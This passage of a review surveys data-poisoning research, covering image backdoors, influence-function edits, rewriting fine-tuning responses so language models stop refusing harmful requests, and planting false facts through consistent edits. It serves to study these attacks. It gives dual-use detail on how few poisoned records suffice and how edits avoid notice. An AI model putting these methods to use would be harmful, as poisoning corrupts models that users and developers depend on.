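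Later success rates vary widely. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a 35% success rate over 100 tests on CIFAR-10, with 1.1% of the images altered. Xu and colleagues altered 1% of the same dataset and averaged 78.94% over 100 photographs of aeroplanes, trying to get each one misclassified as each of the nine other classes. They also replaced existing images with altered versions.

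About 59% of the attacks succeeded in all eight training runs, while 17% succeeded in fewer than 40% of runs. To find out what made a target easy, Xu and colleagues trained many clean models and recorded how consistently each one classified the target correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47.28% of the time on the aeroplanes that models got right most consistently, compared with 93.83% on those they got right least consistently.

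Some of those easy successes mean little. Clean models classified one of the car photographs correctly less than 3% of the time, so the attack only had to influence which mistake a model made. A model's final confidence was a poor guide to which targets were safe. In one comparison, clean models averaged more than 99.8% confidence on each of two groups of aeroplanes, yet attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time on one group and 90.5% on the other.

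The consistency of the target mattered more when the budget was smaller. With 1% of the images altered, attacks on photographs of dogs nearly always worked. At 0.1%, or 50 images, they worked 66.2% of the time on the inconsistent targets and 26.3% on the consistent ones. In another test on consistently classified images, which were harder to attack, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 63.8% to 72.5%. The pattern did not hold on Tiny ImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, where the least consistent targets were often the hardest to attack. Xu and colleagues suspect that their models had not learned this dataset well enough for the consistency measure to work.

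### Stamped images

In the second half of their evaluation, Khan and Abusaqer planted a backdoor in existing records. They put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of some training images and relabeled those images as class 0, which is the digit zero in MNIST and a T-shirt in Fashion-MNIST. Then they put the same square on test images from the other nine classes and counted how many the model classified as class 0.

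With 5% of the training images altered, the trigger worked on between 96.67% and 100% of the stamped test images. Accuracy on ordinary test images fell by at most 0.70 points, and it rose very slightly for two of the six combinations of dataset and model. Altering 20% of the training images lowered accuracy by at most 3.30 points. The random forest was the most accurate model on both datasets, but the trigger worked every time on the digits, so a model that resists random label errors can still be easy to backdoor.

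At the 5% level, both halves of the evaluation put 400 wrong labels into 8,000 records. The random flips were unrelated errors that largely cancelled out, while the stamped images all paired the same mark with the same label. That corner is normally black in the digits, so almost no clean images had a white square there to weaken the association. However, 5% was the smallest share Khan and Abusaqer tried, so their results do not show how few stamped images would have been enough.

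A backdoor attack needs neither a visible square nor a wrong label, which together are easy for a person to notice. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi cite 2023 work by Jha, Hayase and Oh, who planted backdoors by changing only labels. Clean-label backdoors mark only images that already belong to the class the attacker wants. *SAGE*, which proposes a method for cleaning training data, tests it against two such attacks. One, Wicked Oddities, keeps the trigger fixed and selects which images to mark, because some contribute more to the attack than others.

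When a class is very small, the trigger may be unnecessary. Dahme added a white patch as a trigger to the relabelled truck recordings, which the network processes as pictures of sound. The network then mistook 94.87% of trucks for cars whether or not the patch was present, because the label changes alone had stopped it from recognising most trucks.

### Changing what occurs together

Corrupting a generative model means changing the new images it produces, which resemble its training data. In *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) changed how often two features occur together without changing how often each one occurs. One example uses CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for features such as "male" and "high cheekbones". The figures below show the largest possible change for this pair.

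| Features in the photograph | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Male, high cheekbones | 13% | 42% |
| Male, no high cheekbones | 29% | 0% |
| Not male, high cheekbones | 32% | 3% |
| Not male, no high cheekbones | 26% | 55% |

Both before and after the alteration, men make up 42% of the photographs and high cheekbones appear in 45%, so a developer who checks each feature separately would see no change. But in the altered data every man has high cheekbones, and hardly anyone else does. The correlation between the two features, on a scale from −1 to 1, rises from −0.25 to above 0.9.

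To make this change, Mohus and colleagues replace existing photographs with other genuine ones that have the desired combination of features. The dataset stays the same size, no pixels are manipulated, and every label can be true, but the dataset gives a false impression of the world. The replacements come from about 40,000 photographs that they had set aside for testing. The largest attack needs 70,170 replacements, so it would have to use some photographs more than once.

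The researchers trained ten clean and ten altered models for each of six combinations of dataset, model and feature pair. In all six, the correlation in the generated images moved in the intended direction. The correlation between cheekbones and sex rose from −0.135 to 0.440 in one type of model and from −0.063 to 0.161 in another. The effect was weaker than in the training data, partly because generative models copy such relationships imperfectly. In a collection of food photographs, the correlation between olive oil and eggs moved only from −0.143 to −0.117. Attempts to link the average amounts of two colours in an image gave mixed results.

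The frequencies of the separate features did not change significantly in the six main tests. Mohus and colleagues describe image quality as nearly unaffected, but their statistics show a significant difference in three of the six tests, with quality worse in two and better in one. They argue that a developer without a clean model for comparison would not notice.

This attack needs far more access to the training data than gradient matching. In the cheekbone example, the attacker replaces 58% of the training set. In a test with a different pair of features, an open mouth and lipstick, the effect was not significant when the attacker controlled 5% of the data but was significant at 10%, or about 12,000 photographs. The model learns the relationship from the dataset as a whole, so the attack does not depend on a small group of critical records.

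### From a benchmark to a deployed system

Researchers who attack a benchmark usually know how the victim will train, and the attack's success can depend on that knowledge. Many developers randomly shift, crop or mirror each image during training. When Geiping and colleagues altered images without accounting for these transformations, their success rate on CIFAR-10 was 100% against a victim who did not transform the images and 32.5% against one who did. Accounting for the transformations raised the second rate to 91.25%.

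Success also depends on the type of model. In a standard set of 100 tests with a pixel limit of 8, images prepared on a ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against the same type of network and 8% against an older type called VGG11. Preparing the images on several types of network at once raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%, so an attacker can partly compensate for not knowing the victim's model. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020), which introduced this set of tests, found that results were highly sensitive to the testing setup and that existing attacks might not carry over to realistic conditions.

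Geiping and colleagues tested the attack on one commercial service, Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains models on customers' uploaded images without revealing how. They altered 0.1% of ImageNet and doubled the limit on pixel changes to 32. The planted mistake was the model's top answer in one of five training runs and among its top five answers in all of them. The attack can therefore work on an unknown system, but one target is not enough to estimate how often it does.

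The target in these gradient-matching tests is also a fixed image file, which the attacker has while preparing the edits. An airport camera would photograph the bag from a new angle and in different light, so success on one file does not show that the model would misclassify the next photograph of the same object. None of these experiments tested whether an attacker could reach the stored data, because the researchers edited their own copies.

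Benchmarks can also make a system look safer than it is. MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 have thousands of images per class, but a deployed system may have to recognise things that appear only a handful of times in its training data. A few wrong labels can then affect most of the examples it learns from.

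## Experiments that edit the most influential records

Gradient matching works with pictures picked at random. An attacker who can find critical records should need fewer edits, and influence functions are one way to look for them. This method works very well on a small image classifier that nearly meets the assumptions behind influence functions. It works much less well on language models, unless the attacker replaces whole responses instead of making subtle edits.

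### One photograph in 1,800

Koh and Liang gave the first demonstration in 2017, using a model that classified photographs as dog or fish. The training set had 900 photographs of each. They took Inception v3, a large pretrained image network, and trained only its last layer, which turns features into an answer. This amounts to fitting logistic regression to the network's features, so the loss is convex, which is the case the influence formula was derived for.

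The model classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly when trained on the unaltered photographs. For each of those 591, Koh and Liang tried to flip the answer by altering training photographs and retraining. Altering one photograph flipped 335 of the answers, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. An attacker could therefore flip almost any single prediction, but each attack used its own edited copy of the training set, so the results do not show that ten edits would ruin the model. Koh and Liang also tried to flip many predictions at once, on 30 photographs of Koh's dog. Altering one training photograph flipped the predictions for 16 of the 30.

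Koh and Liang allowed only pixel changes small enough to disappear when rounded to the whole-number brightness levels of an ordinary image file. Nobody could see such an edit, but saving the picture as an ordinary file would also erase it, so a real attacker would need a dataset stored at higher precision or would have to make larger changes. The edits moved the photographs by less than 1% of the average distance between a photograph and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but by about that whole distance when measured in the network's features.

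The attack worked well when it altered ambiguous or mislabelled photographs, which the model fits badly. The training photograph that flipped the model's predictions for pictures of Koh's dog shows both a dog and a fish. The model was 77% confident about that photograph and at least 90% confident about every other one in the training set. Koh and Liang expected the attack to become harder with more training data. Freezing the features probably also helped the attack, since an edit tuned to one set of features may fail when retraining changes them.

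Thota and Nilizadeh (2024), in *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, applied the idea to models that summarise documents. They fine-tuned three models on 2,000 records, scored the records for influence, and replaced the summaries of the most influential ones with versions that stated the opposite. Altering 5% of the records changed the models slightly, and altering 30% changed them a great deal. With 10% altered, one model summarised a report of a book theft by saying that the thieves had not stolen the books. They report no run with randomly chosen records, so it is unclear how much the influence scores contributed. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, have since used influence scores to find altered records.

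### Infusion on images

Rosser and colleagues extended Koh and Liang's attack to networks with no frozen layers and to text. Their method, called Infusion, starts with a trained network and an output to raise, such as the probability the network assigns to "ship" when shown a photograph of a car. They score every training record with the reweighting formula, using EK-FAC for the curvature, and pick the 100 records whose removal should raise the chosen output most. They then use the altering formula to find which way to change each pixel, and make the changes in 50 small steps. The altered images replace the originals.

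The main test used a small ResNet and 45,000 images from CIFAR-10. The clean network trained for ten passes over the images. For the attack, Rosser and colleagues started from the clean network after its ninth pass and repeated only the tenth, using the 100 altered images in place of the originals. They did this for 200 test images with each of the ten classes as the target, for a total of 2,000 runs.

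The probability of the target class rose in every run, by 23.2 percentage points on average. The rises varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27.6 points. The target class was the network's top answer in 10% of the runs before the edits and 37.4% after them. The starting figure was 10% because each of the ten classes took a turn as the target for each image, and one of them was already the top answer. In the other 1,800 of the 2,000 runs, the edits changed the top answer to the target 547 times, or about 30%.

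To see what the calculated edits contributed, Rosser and colleagues ran three other attacks, 50 times each. Random noise of the same maximum size had almost no effect, so the direction of the pixel changes matters. Infusion did substantially better than replacing the single most influential training image with a copy of the test image under the wrong label. Replacing all 100 influential images with such copies generally beat Infusion, though Infusion came close in some runs. A hundred mislabeled copies of one image would be easy to spot, while Rosser and colleagues describe their own edits as invisible to the eye.

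Rosser and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the 100 images. Choosing them at random, or taking the last 100 in the training order, gave a markedly weaker effect than using the influence ranking. The reweighting score was therefore a useful guide to which records to edit in this test, even though it estimates the effect of deleting them. They did not try ranking images by the altering formula, which estimates the effect of an edit directly.

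Even with this selection, Infusion does not look stronger than gradient matching, which needs no ranking. Xu and colleagues' gradient-matching attacks altered half as many images and succeeded between about a quarter and two thirds of the time, depending on the target, in networks trained from scratch. The comparison is rough because the networks and the limits on pixel changes differed. But Infusion's edits had to affect only the last tenth of training, and their effect generally shrank with longer retraining. Someone who edited a stored dataset in advance would need the edits to work over the full training run.

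An attacker who lacks the victim's model has to prepare the edits on a substitute. Rosser and colleagues tested this on the ResNet and a simple convolutional network, using 300 combinations of test image and target class. Edits prepared on one network sometimes raised the target class's probability in the other by 20 to 50 percentage points, but the effect was usually weaker than on the same type of network. Edits transferred better from the convolutional network to the ResNet than in the other direction. The published results include only the best of three test images for each pair of classes, so a typical attempt would do worse.

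### Infusion on text

Small changes are harder to define for text than for images, because a letter can't be made slightly more like another letter. Rosser and colleagues first avoided this problem with an artificial task, encrypting text with a Caesar cipher. The cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "abba" into "bccb". They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 30,000 examples that each gave a shift, a plain text and its encrypted form. They then tried to make the model use a different shift from the one in the prompt by altering the 100 most influential examples, about 0.3% of the data. For each letter in those examples, they added numbers to the model's internal representation. Such an edit can't be saved as text, and Rosser and colleagues call it unrealistic for an attacker.

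Even with this advantage, the attack rarely changed an answer. In one example, the prompt asked for a shift of 16 and the attack aimed for 9. The log-probability of 9 rose by 2.24 relative to that of the correct shift, more than for any other wrong shift, but the model still assigned a high probability to the correct shift. Across 1,517 combinations, the attack did better with a 26-letter alphabet when the difference between the two shifts was even, and it did worse overall with 29 letters, a prime number. Transformers often represent this kind of arithmetic with repeating patterns, and an alphabet whose length has factors gives the attack more such patterns to exploit. Rosser and colleagues conclude that their edits mostly strengthen tendencies that a model already has.

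The second test used real edits to words. Rosser and colleagues trained a language model with 8 million weights on 2.12 million short, simple stories. They then tried to make it predict one animal in place of another, such as "cat" where the correct word was "bee". For each pair of animals, they edited 100 of the 64,000 stories in the last stretch of training and repeated that stretch. The edits changed about 19 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each edited story, roughly a tenth of the text.

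The aim of such an edit can be hard to guess. In one story, the procedure removed the word "cat" and added "bee" and "hive" to make "cat" more likely than "bee", the reverse of what a person would probably do. Rosser and colleagues suggest that edits like these could pass filters that look for examples of the unwanted behaviour, but they did not test any filters.

Across 90 pairs of different animals, the probability of the chosen animal rose significantly more than that of the eight others. It exceeded the probability of the correct animal at only about 0.1% of the positions tested. The model was larger than the cipher model and had far more training data, the influence estimates were less accurate, and the edits had to consist of real tokens. Any of these differences could have weakened the effect.

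Rosser and colleagues say there is "not good evidence" that their attacks would survive full pretraining or the fine-tuning that usually follows it. They add that an attacker needs only one working combination, while a defender has to guard against all of them. That is a reason to keep testing the method, but it does not show that a working combination exists for a large language model.

### Replacing whole responses

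In a fine-tuning record made of an instruction and a response, replacing the response is a label edit, and it can change what a model learns from the record far more than swapping 19 tokens does. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, also used influence scores but did not try to hide the edits. They mainly wanted to find out whether influence scores identify useful places to intervene, but an attacker could use the same procedure.

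The researchers fine-tuned four open models, with about 1 to 7 billion weights, on 64,000 records. They wanted to change abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. For each model, they used the influence formula to rank the records by how much each one encouraged abstention. They then took the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600 records, each 2.5% of the data, and tested four changes on each group separately: deleting the records, doubling their weight in the loss, replacing their responses with refusals to answer, and replacing their responses with statements of compliance such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." They made the same changes to randomly chosen records for comparison. After each change, they repeated the fine-tuning from the same starting model, so the edits had to work through the full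 run and not just its last part.

Deletion and doubling had weak, erratic effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern either. Rewriting moved the models in the intended direction, and its effect grew as Luo and colleagues increased the number of rewritten records from 800 to 3,200. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after the researchers rewrote 1,600 responses as refusals.

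| Model | No edits | Random records | Top of the ranking | Bottom of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting records from the more effective end of the ranking raised abstention by 14 to 21 percentage points, compared with at most 5.5 for random records. The more effective end differed between models, so an attacker would have to test both. For Gemma, the less effective end beat random selection by less than two points. The models also declined more questions that they should have answered, though their overall accuracy changed little.

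Records at the bottom of the ranking, which supposedly discourage abstention, often made the best targets. One of them contains a question about whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the original response is a long answer. Replacing that answer with a refusal reverses what the model learns from the record. A record at the top contains a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the original response is already a refusal, so substituting another one adds less.

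Both examples are about questions that may have no answer, which suggests that an attacker could find suitable records without influence scores. Luo and colleagues tested this by selecting the records that the model represented as most unanswerable. Rewriting the responses in these records to comply had about as large an effect as when the records were chosen by influence score. Rewriting them as refusals had a much smaller effect, probably because many of the original responses already declined. The researchers also compared several other selection methods on the smallest model, and the influence ranking gave the largest lasting effects.

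The changes were fairly narrow. Abstention rose most on the two kinds of question that Luo and colleagues used to compute the scores, and little on questions that only lacked context. The smallest model scored about the same as before on general tests. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell by about two points, but rewriting random records had the same effect. A developer who tested only general ability would probably not notice the change.

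Luo and colleagues also used the ranking from the 1-billion-weight OLMo2 to choose which records to rewrite for the other three models, and this generally worked much better than choosing at random. Only the choice of records has to transfer, because a refusal written in plain English means much the same to any language model, whereas Infusion's pixel changes depend on the details of one network. However, anyone who read the records would notice 1,600 stock responses that do not fit their questions.

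### How much selection adds

Edits that remove a safeguard are the more worrying security risk. Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7-billion-weight OLMo2, this time targeting its refusal of harmful requests. They ranked the records by their estimated effect on refusal and rewrote 1,600 responses as statements of compliance. The scores below come from six of their safety tests, and higher scores mean safer behaviour.

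| Test | No edits | Random records | Top of the ranking | Bottom of the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 84.1 | 63.1 | 41.6 | 58.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 93.7 | 67.7 | 51.4 | 65.7 |
| TrustLLM | 76.3 | 57.3 | 44.5 | 48.8 |
| ToxiGen | 95.8 | 93.6 | 78.7 | 83.9 |
| WildJailbreak (harmful requests) | 79.2 | 34.6 | 33.4 | 47.1 |
| Do Anything Now | 69.3 | 52.0 | 56.7 | 54.7 |

On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rewriting the top-ranked records lowered the score by 42.5 points, about twice the 21-point drop from rewriting random ones. On ToxiGen, which tests for hateful text, nearly all of the damage came from choosing top-ranked records rather than random ones.

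On WildJailbreak, whose requests are written to get around a model's safeguards, rewriting random records did almost as much damage as rewriting the top-ranked ones, and more than rewriting the bottom-ranked ones. On Do Anything Now, a collection of prompts that tell the model to ignore its rules, rewriting random records did the most damage. Scores on two further tests, of hazardous knowledge and of stereotyping, moved by four points or less whichever records Luo and colleagues rewrote. They give no margins of error for these scores, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The scores also come from an early stage of fine-tuning, when the model's average safety score was still rising.

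An attacker who can rewrite 2.5% of the responses can thus do serious harm without ranking the records by influence. Selecting the most influential records increases the harm on most of these tests, but rewriting the responses matters more. Deleting records or doubling their weight left the HarmBench score between 80.6 and 86.3, whether the records were chosen at random or by influence.

### When removing influential data does little

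In July 2026, Rosser and Lee described a broader failure of deletion in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. Rosser had also led the work on Infusion. Rosser and Lee started with OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that here concentrated on mathematics, code, reasoning and instructions. They fine-tuned it on 25,000 records and studied seven habits that became stronger, including using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, leaning liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

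Researchers scored every record for its contribution to each of the model's habits, using influence functions, measurements of the model's internal activity, and a second language model that graded the records. Then they deleted the top 10% or 25%, retrained the model, and compared the result with deleting the same number at random. Refusal was the one clear exception; for most habits, the targeted deletions did no better than the random ones. For example, only about 0.2% of the records told a user that a feeling or concern was valid, but deleting the 10% that seemed most responsible did not make the model say it less often.

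The influence scores are part of the problem. Rosser and Lee trained a model on 6,000 records of risky financial advice mixed with 6,000 harmless ones. Training on the risky records is known to make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, and this model did so 18.7% of the time. Deleting half of the 12,000 records at random lowered the rate to 13.9%. Deleting half by influence score lowered it only to 12.2%, even though 71% of the deleted records were risky. When the language model that read the records chose which 6,000 to delete, 97% of its choices were risky and the rate fell to zero. But even this method failed on most of the seven habits, so better scores alone would not have solved the problem.

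### Why rewriting can work where deletion fails

Deleting a record changes little if other records teach the same thing or the model already knew it. Rosser and Lee think the second explanation is more likely for most of the habits they studied. In their view, mid-training had already taught the model to act like an assistant, including these habits, and fine-tuning on almost any chat data brought that behavior out. When they fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, all the habits except refusal appeared, though some were weaker. Refusal did not increase at all, so it seems to have depended on particular records, which would explain why deleting records could reduce it.

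Replacing a response removes the old training signal and adds a new one. In the ten-record example, deleting the far record changed nothing, but editing its label moved the line a long way. Something similar can happen in a language model. If the model already predicts a response well, the record has a small gradient and deleting it does little, but replacing the response with one to which the model assigns a low probability gives the record a large gradient. Luo and colleagues checked this by recalculating the influence scores with the new responses. The scores of the rewritten records moved strongly towards abstention, and those from the bottom of the ranking changed from discouraging it to encouraging it.

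The two studies also covered different sets of behaviours. Luo and colleagues tested abstention and refusal, and refusal is the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could clearly reduce by deleting data. Luo and colleagues' success with rewriting is therefore weak evidence that rewriting would also change political leaning or style.

Rosser and Lee found an exception. They removed the marks for bold type from the training data, but the model used bold in as many of its answers as before. The edit may have failed because it left nearly every word of a response in place, whereas Luo and colleagues replaced the whole response. Nobody has tested this explanation, so we cannot yet assume that rewriting works on every habit.

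Ranking records by influence can also work poorly because records act together. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested this with an injection attack, adding backdoor records to the fine-tuning data of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. With the number of added records fixed, the backdoor worked between 3% and 80% of the time, depending on which set they added. Influence scores rate each record separately, so they can favour several records that teach the same thing and miss others that work well in combination. A method that learned to score whole sets raised the success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best influence-based selection. The study did not edit or delete existing records, but overlap should weaken a deletion in the same way. If 50 records teach a model the same habit, deleting the ten with the highest scores leaves 40 that still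 teach it.

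## Experiments that teach language models a false fact

A fact usually appears in more than one record of a language model's training data. If an attacker changes only some of those records, the model still trains on the correct version in the others. The number of edits an attacker needs therefore depends on how often the fact appears.

Suppose n documents state a fact, and an attacker wants a share s of those statements to be false. Editing the existing documents takes sn edits. An attacker who can only add documents needs sn/(1 − s) of them, because all the true statements remain. For a fact in 1,000 documents, making half the statements false takes 500 edits or 1,000 additions, and making nine tenths false takes 900 edits or 9,000 additions. If only four documents state the fact, two edits make half the statements false.

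This arithmetic counts every document equally, including copies. If ten websites carry the same encyclopedia article and the developer keeps all ten, editing the original changes only one of them.

### How often a model has to see a fact

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that a few countries, such as the United States and France, appear very often in the training text of OLMo-2-13B, an open language model, and most others appear far less. One edited page will hardly change what a model learns about the capital of France. The page could be a large part of the training text about a small territory, but a model may learn nothing from a fact that appears only once.

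*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a test in which researchers trained models with 360 million weights on invented facts, which no other text could confirm or contradict. They varied how many times the training text stated each fact. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. Studies of ordinary text suggest that models learn even more slowly, possibly because these studies count every mention of a name, including the many pages that mention a country without giving its capital.

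A finished model can memorise a single statement much faster if it reads the same words repeatedly. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught invented facts to a model with 1.5 billion weights. They wrote each fact in a fixed format, with a meaningless symbol in place of words such as "is the mother of". After three passes over 100 facts about authors, the model could complete 48% of them in that format, and after six it could complete them all. But even after 20 passes, it correctly answered only 36% of ordinary questions about the five kinds of fact in the study. One more pass, over 50 facts of each kind in normal phrasing, raised accuracy to 76% on facts the model had never seen phrased that way.

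A single edited record is therefore most likely to matter in fine-tuning, where developers may go through a small dataset several times. In pretraining, the most exposed facts are probably those that appear often enough for the model to learn them but rarely enough for an attacker to change most of their mentions. This is an inference, because these experiments taught models new facts and did not overturn old ones. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked what a model with a billion weights learned and forgot during training. The model recalled frequent facts better, but other factors, such as when a fact first appeared, may also have affected recall.

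### When a tenth, half or nine tenths of the statements are false

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the share of false statements in the training data. They continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on statements about 52 facts from subjects such as geography and chemistry. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one. For example, the rubber object that hockey players hit was either a puck or a ball. The statements came in several styles, including encyclopedia articles, news reports and forum posts.

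When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. When half were false, the figure was 27–33%, and at nine tenths or more it was above 55%, with a peak of about 64% for the largest model. (The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from half to all, which overstates the effect at half.)

Another 25–35% of the answers typically matched neither version. If that share was 30%, the false version accounted for about 10%, 43% and 79% of the remaining answers when it appeared in 10%, 50% and 90% of the statements. So the models roughly reproduced the mixture they had just been trained on, and their earlier training did little to preserve the true answers. This suggests that an attacker who changes a tenth of the statements about a fact would get a false answer only occasionally.

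Concrete, widely stated facts shifted more than specialised or time-bound ones. This goes against the simple frequency argument, which predicts that the many true statements in the original training data should protect them. This may be because the new text treated every fact the same way, so it contained no extra true statements of famous facts. If so, an attacker targeting a continual pretraining run has to outweigh the true statements in the newly collected text, and those in the much larger original dataset matter less.

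The model's preference tended to stay the same for long stretches and then flip suddenly. When all the statements were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 training steps. At four passages per step, that is fewer than 80 passages about each fact.

These conditions strongly favoured the attack, because the new text contained only the 52 facts. A real update would include a great deal of unrelated text, and this experiment doesn't show how many false statements an attacker would then need. The training also sharply lowered the models' scores on a test of commonsense reasoning, much more than the same kind of training on true statements did. When Churina and colleagues asked a model to justify a false answer early in training, it gave fluent explanations, such as that helium has four protons. Later, it still gave the false answer, but its explanations broke down into fragments and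 repeated phrases. An attacker who wanted to go unnoticed would have to stop training well before that point.

### True and false versions of the same text

The effect of an edit is easiest to see when two models are trained on text that differs only in the edited words. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) makes this comparison for capital cities. One model was trained on statements such as "The capital of France is Paris", and another on the same statements in the same positions, with Berlin in place of Paris. The researchers wrote these statements and added them in a further round of training rather than altering an existing dataset. But an editor who changed every one of the first model's statements would cause the same difference between the models.

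They repeated the test with eight models of 0.5 to 48 billion weights. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models ranked the false capital above the true one on 95.8–100% of direct questions. After 500, each of the two smallest models still ranked the true capital higher in 15 of 33 cases. Overturning a familiar fact therefore took hundreds of false statements, even with no true ones alongside them.

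A model that gives a false answer to a question might not use that answer in other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a guessing game in which a simple program tries to identify a country's capital from eight cities. The program asks the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is among four of the cities, and then picks the city that best fits the answers. The training text contained nothing about the game. The table shows five of the eight models.

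| Model | False capital preferred on direct questions | False capital picked in the game, after true training | False capital picked in the game, after false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Across all eight models, false training raised the share of games that ended with the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points, but it also caused other errors. With Gemma, 88.1% of games ended with the true capital after true training and 61.7% after false training, and most of the additional errors were cities other than the planted one. A mixture of answers that fit Paris and Berlin can lead the program to a third city.

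The reverse also happened. After 500 false statements per country, the smallest model switched from the true capital to the false one in 63 games. In 26 of them, it still preferred the true capital when asked directly. A developer who checks a fact with one direct question can therefore miss an attack that has changed how the model uses that fact.

A second experiment by Tian and Rizoiu used real misinformation. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had reported legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged with lighting fires on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the false posts, on corrected versions of the same posts, or on unrelated text. The passages made up 1.76% of the new training text. They then asked each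 model to write summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

Of the 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, 15 included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 for the corrected posts and 1 of 36 for the unrelated text. The count for the false posts ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12 across three training runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Ten of the twelve requests did not mention arson. A few false passages can therefore affect a model's answers even when mixed with other text, at least when little of that text covers the same event.

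The wording of the posts mattered more than the number in them. Models kept asserting the arrests after they stopped repeating the figure of 183. When the researchers kept the misleading wording but changed the number to 24, the resulting models still reported arrests. An editor who changed "faced legal action" to "were arrested for arson" could mislead a model while leaving every figure in the document correct.

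### One falsehood or many different ones

Errors about a fact largely cancel out when they differ from one another, as random label flips did for image classifiers. If an attacker changes 60 of the 100 documents that give a town's founding year, and all 60 now give the same wrong year, that year outnumbers the true one by 60 to 40. But if each of the 60 gives a different wrong year, the true year is still by far the most common.

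Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether language models discount scattered errors even more than this counting implies. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one dataset, each wrong solution contained its own random error. In the other, all wrong solutions to problems of the same type followed a single false rule.

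To score a model, Krestnikov added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the error-making program could have written and compared the total with the probability of the correct solution:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions).

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. The largest model in this series, with 86 million weights, scored 59.0% when the errors were random. With the consistent false rule it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% when Krestnikov counted only problems whose solutions were equally long. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution with either kind of error. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion weights, trained on related data, scored 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% with the consistent rule.

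The extra reduction in probability for scattered errors is real but small. A more common method, which compares the correct solution with one wrong solution, made it look several times larger. The 86-million-weight model ranked the correct solution higher in 87.4% of such pairs, mainly because it spread its remaining probability over many possible errors. Krestnikov withdrew some earlier conclusions that relied on that method.

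The contrast between random errors and a consistent false rule grew when false solutions outnumbered true ones. With four random errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-weight model still gave the correct one a 36.1% share, where frequency alone would give 20%. When one false rule supplied 80% of the solutions, models preferred the false solution in 90% of pairs. The exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a calculation. Although this rule was consistent, the correct solution had the larger share, 55.6% in the largest model, and Krestnikov cannot fully explain why.

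### Swapping names in Wikipedia articles

Krestnikov also altered real text, which makes this test a direct model of a content edit. The researcher took 20,000 paragraphs from the English Wikipedia and replaced the names in two ways. In the random version, each name was replaced with another of the same kind, chosen anew each time, so "France" might become "Peru" in one sentence and "Norway" in the next. The consistent version used one fixed list of replacements, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Neither version changed anything else in the text.

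The models trained on an even mixture of original and altered paragraphs, then chose between the original and altered versions of 2,000 unseen paragraphs. With consistent replacement, they preferred the original in 45.9–48.7% of cases, so they did not favour the true version. With random replacement, they preferred the original in 69.5–71.5% of cases. Krestnikov does not conclude from this that models filter out scattered errors, because there are so many possible random replacements that a model with no preference for truth would also rank the original higher nearly every time.

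An attacker with access to an archive could make the consistent version with find-and-replace. The experiment does not show that a few such edits would be enough, because half of the paragraphs were false and the models had no earlier knowledge of France or Japan. A fixed list also makes the altered paragraphs agree with each other, including any about Tokyo as the capital of Japan. Someone who changes only the capital of France in a few articles leaves many nearby sentences that still fit Paris.

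### Studies that add whole documents

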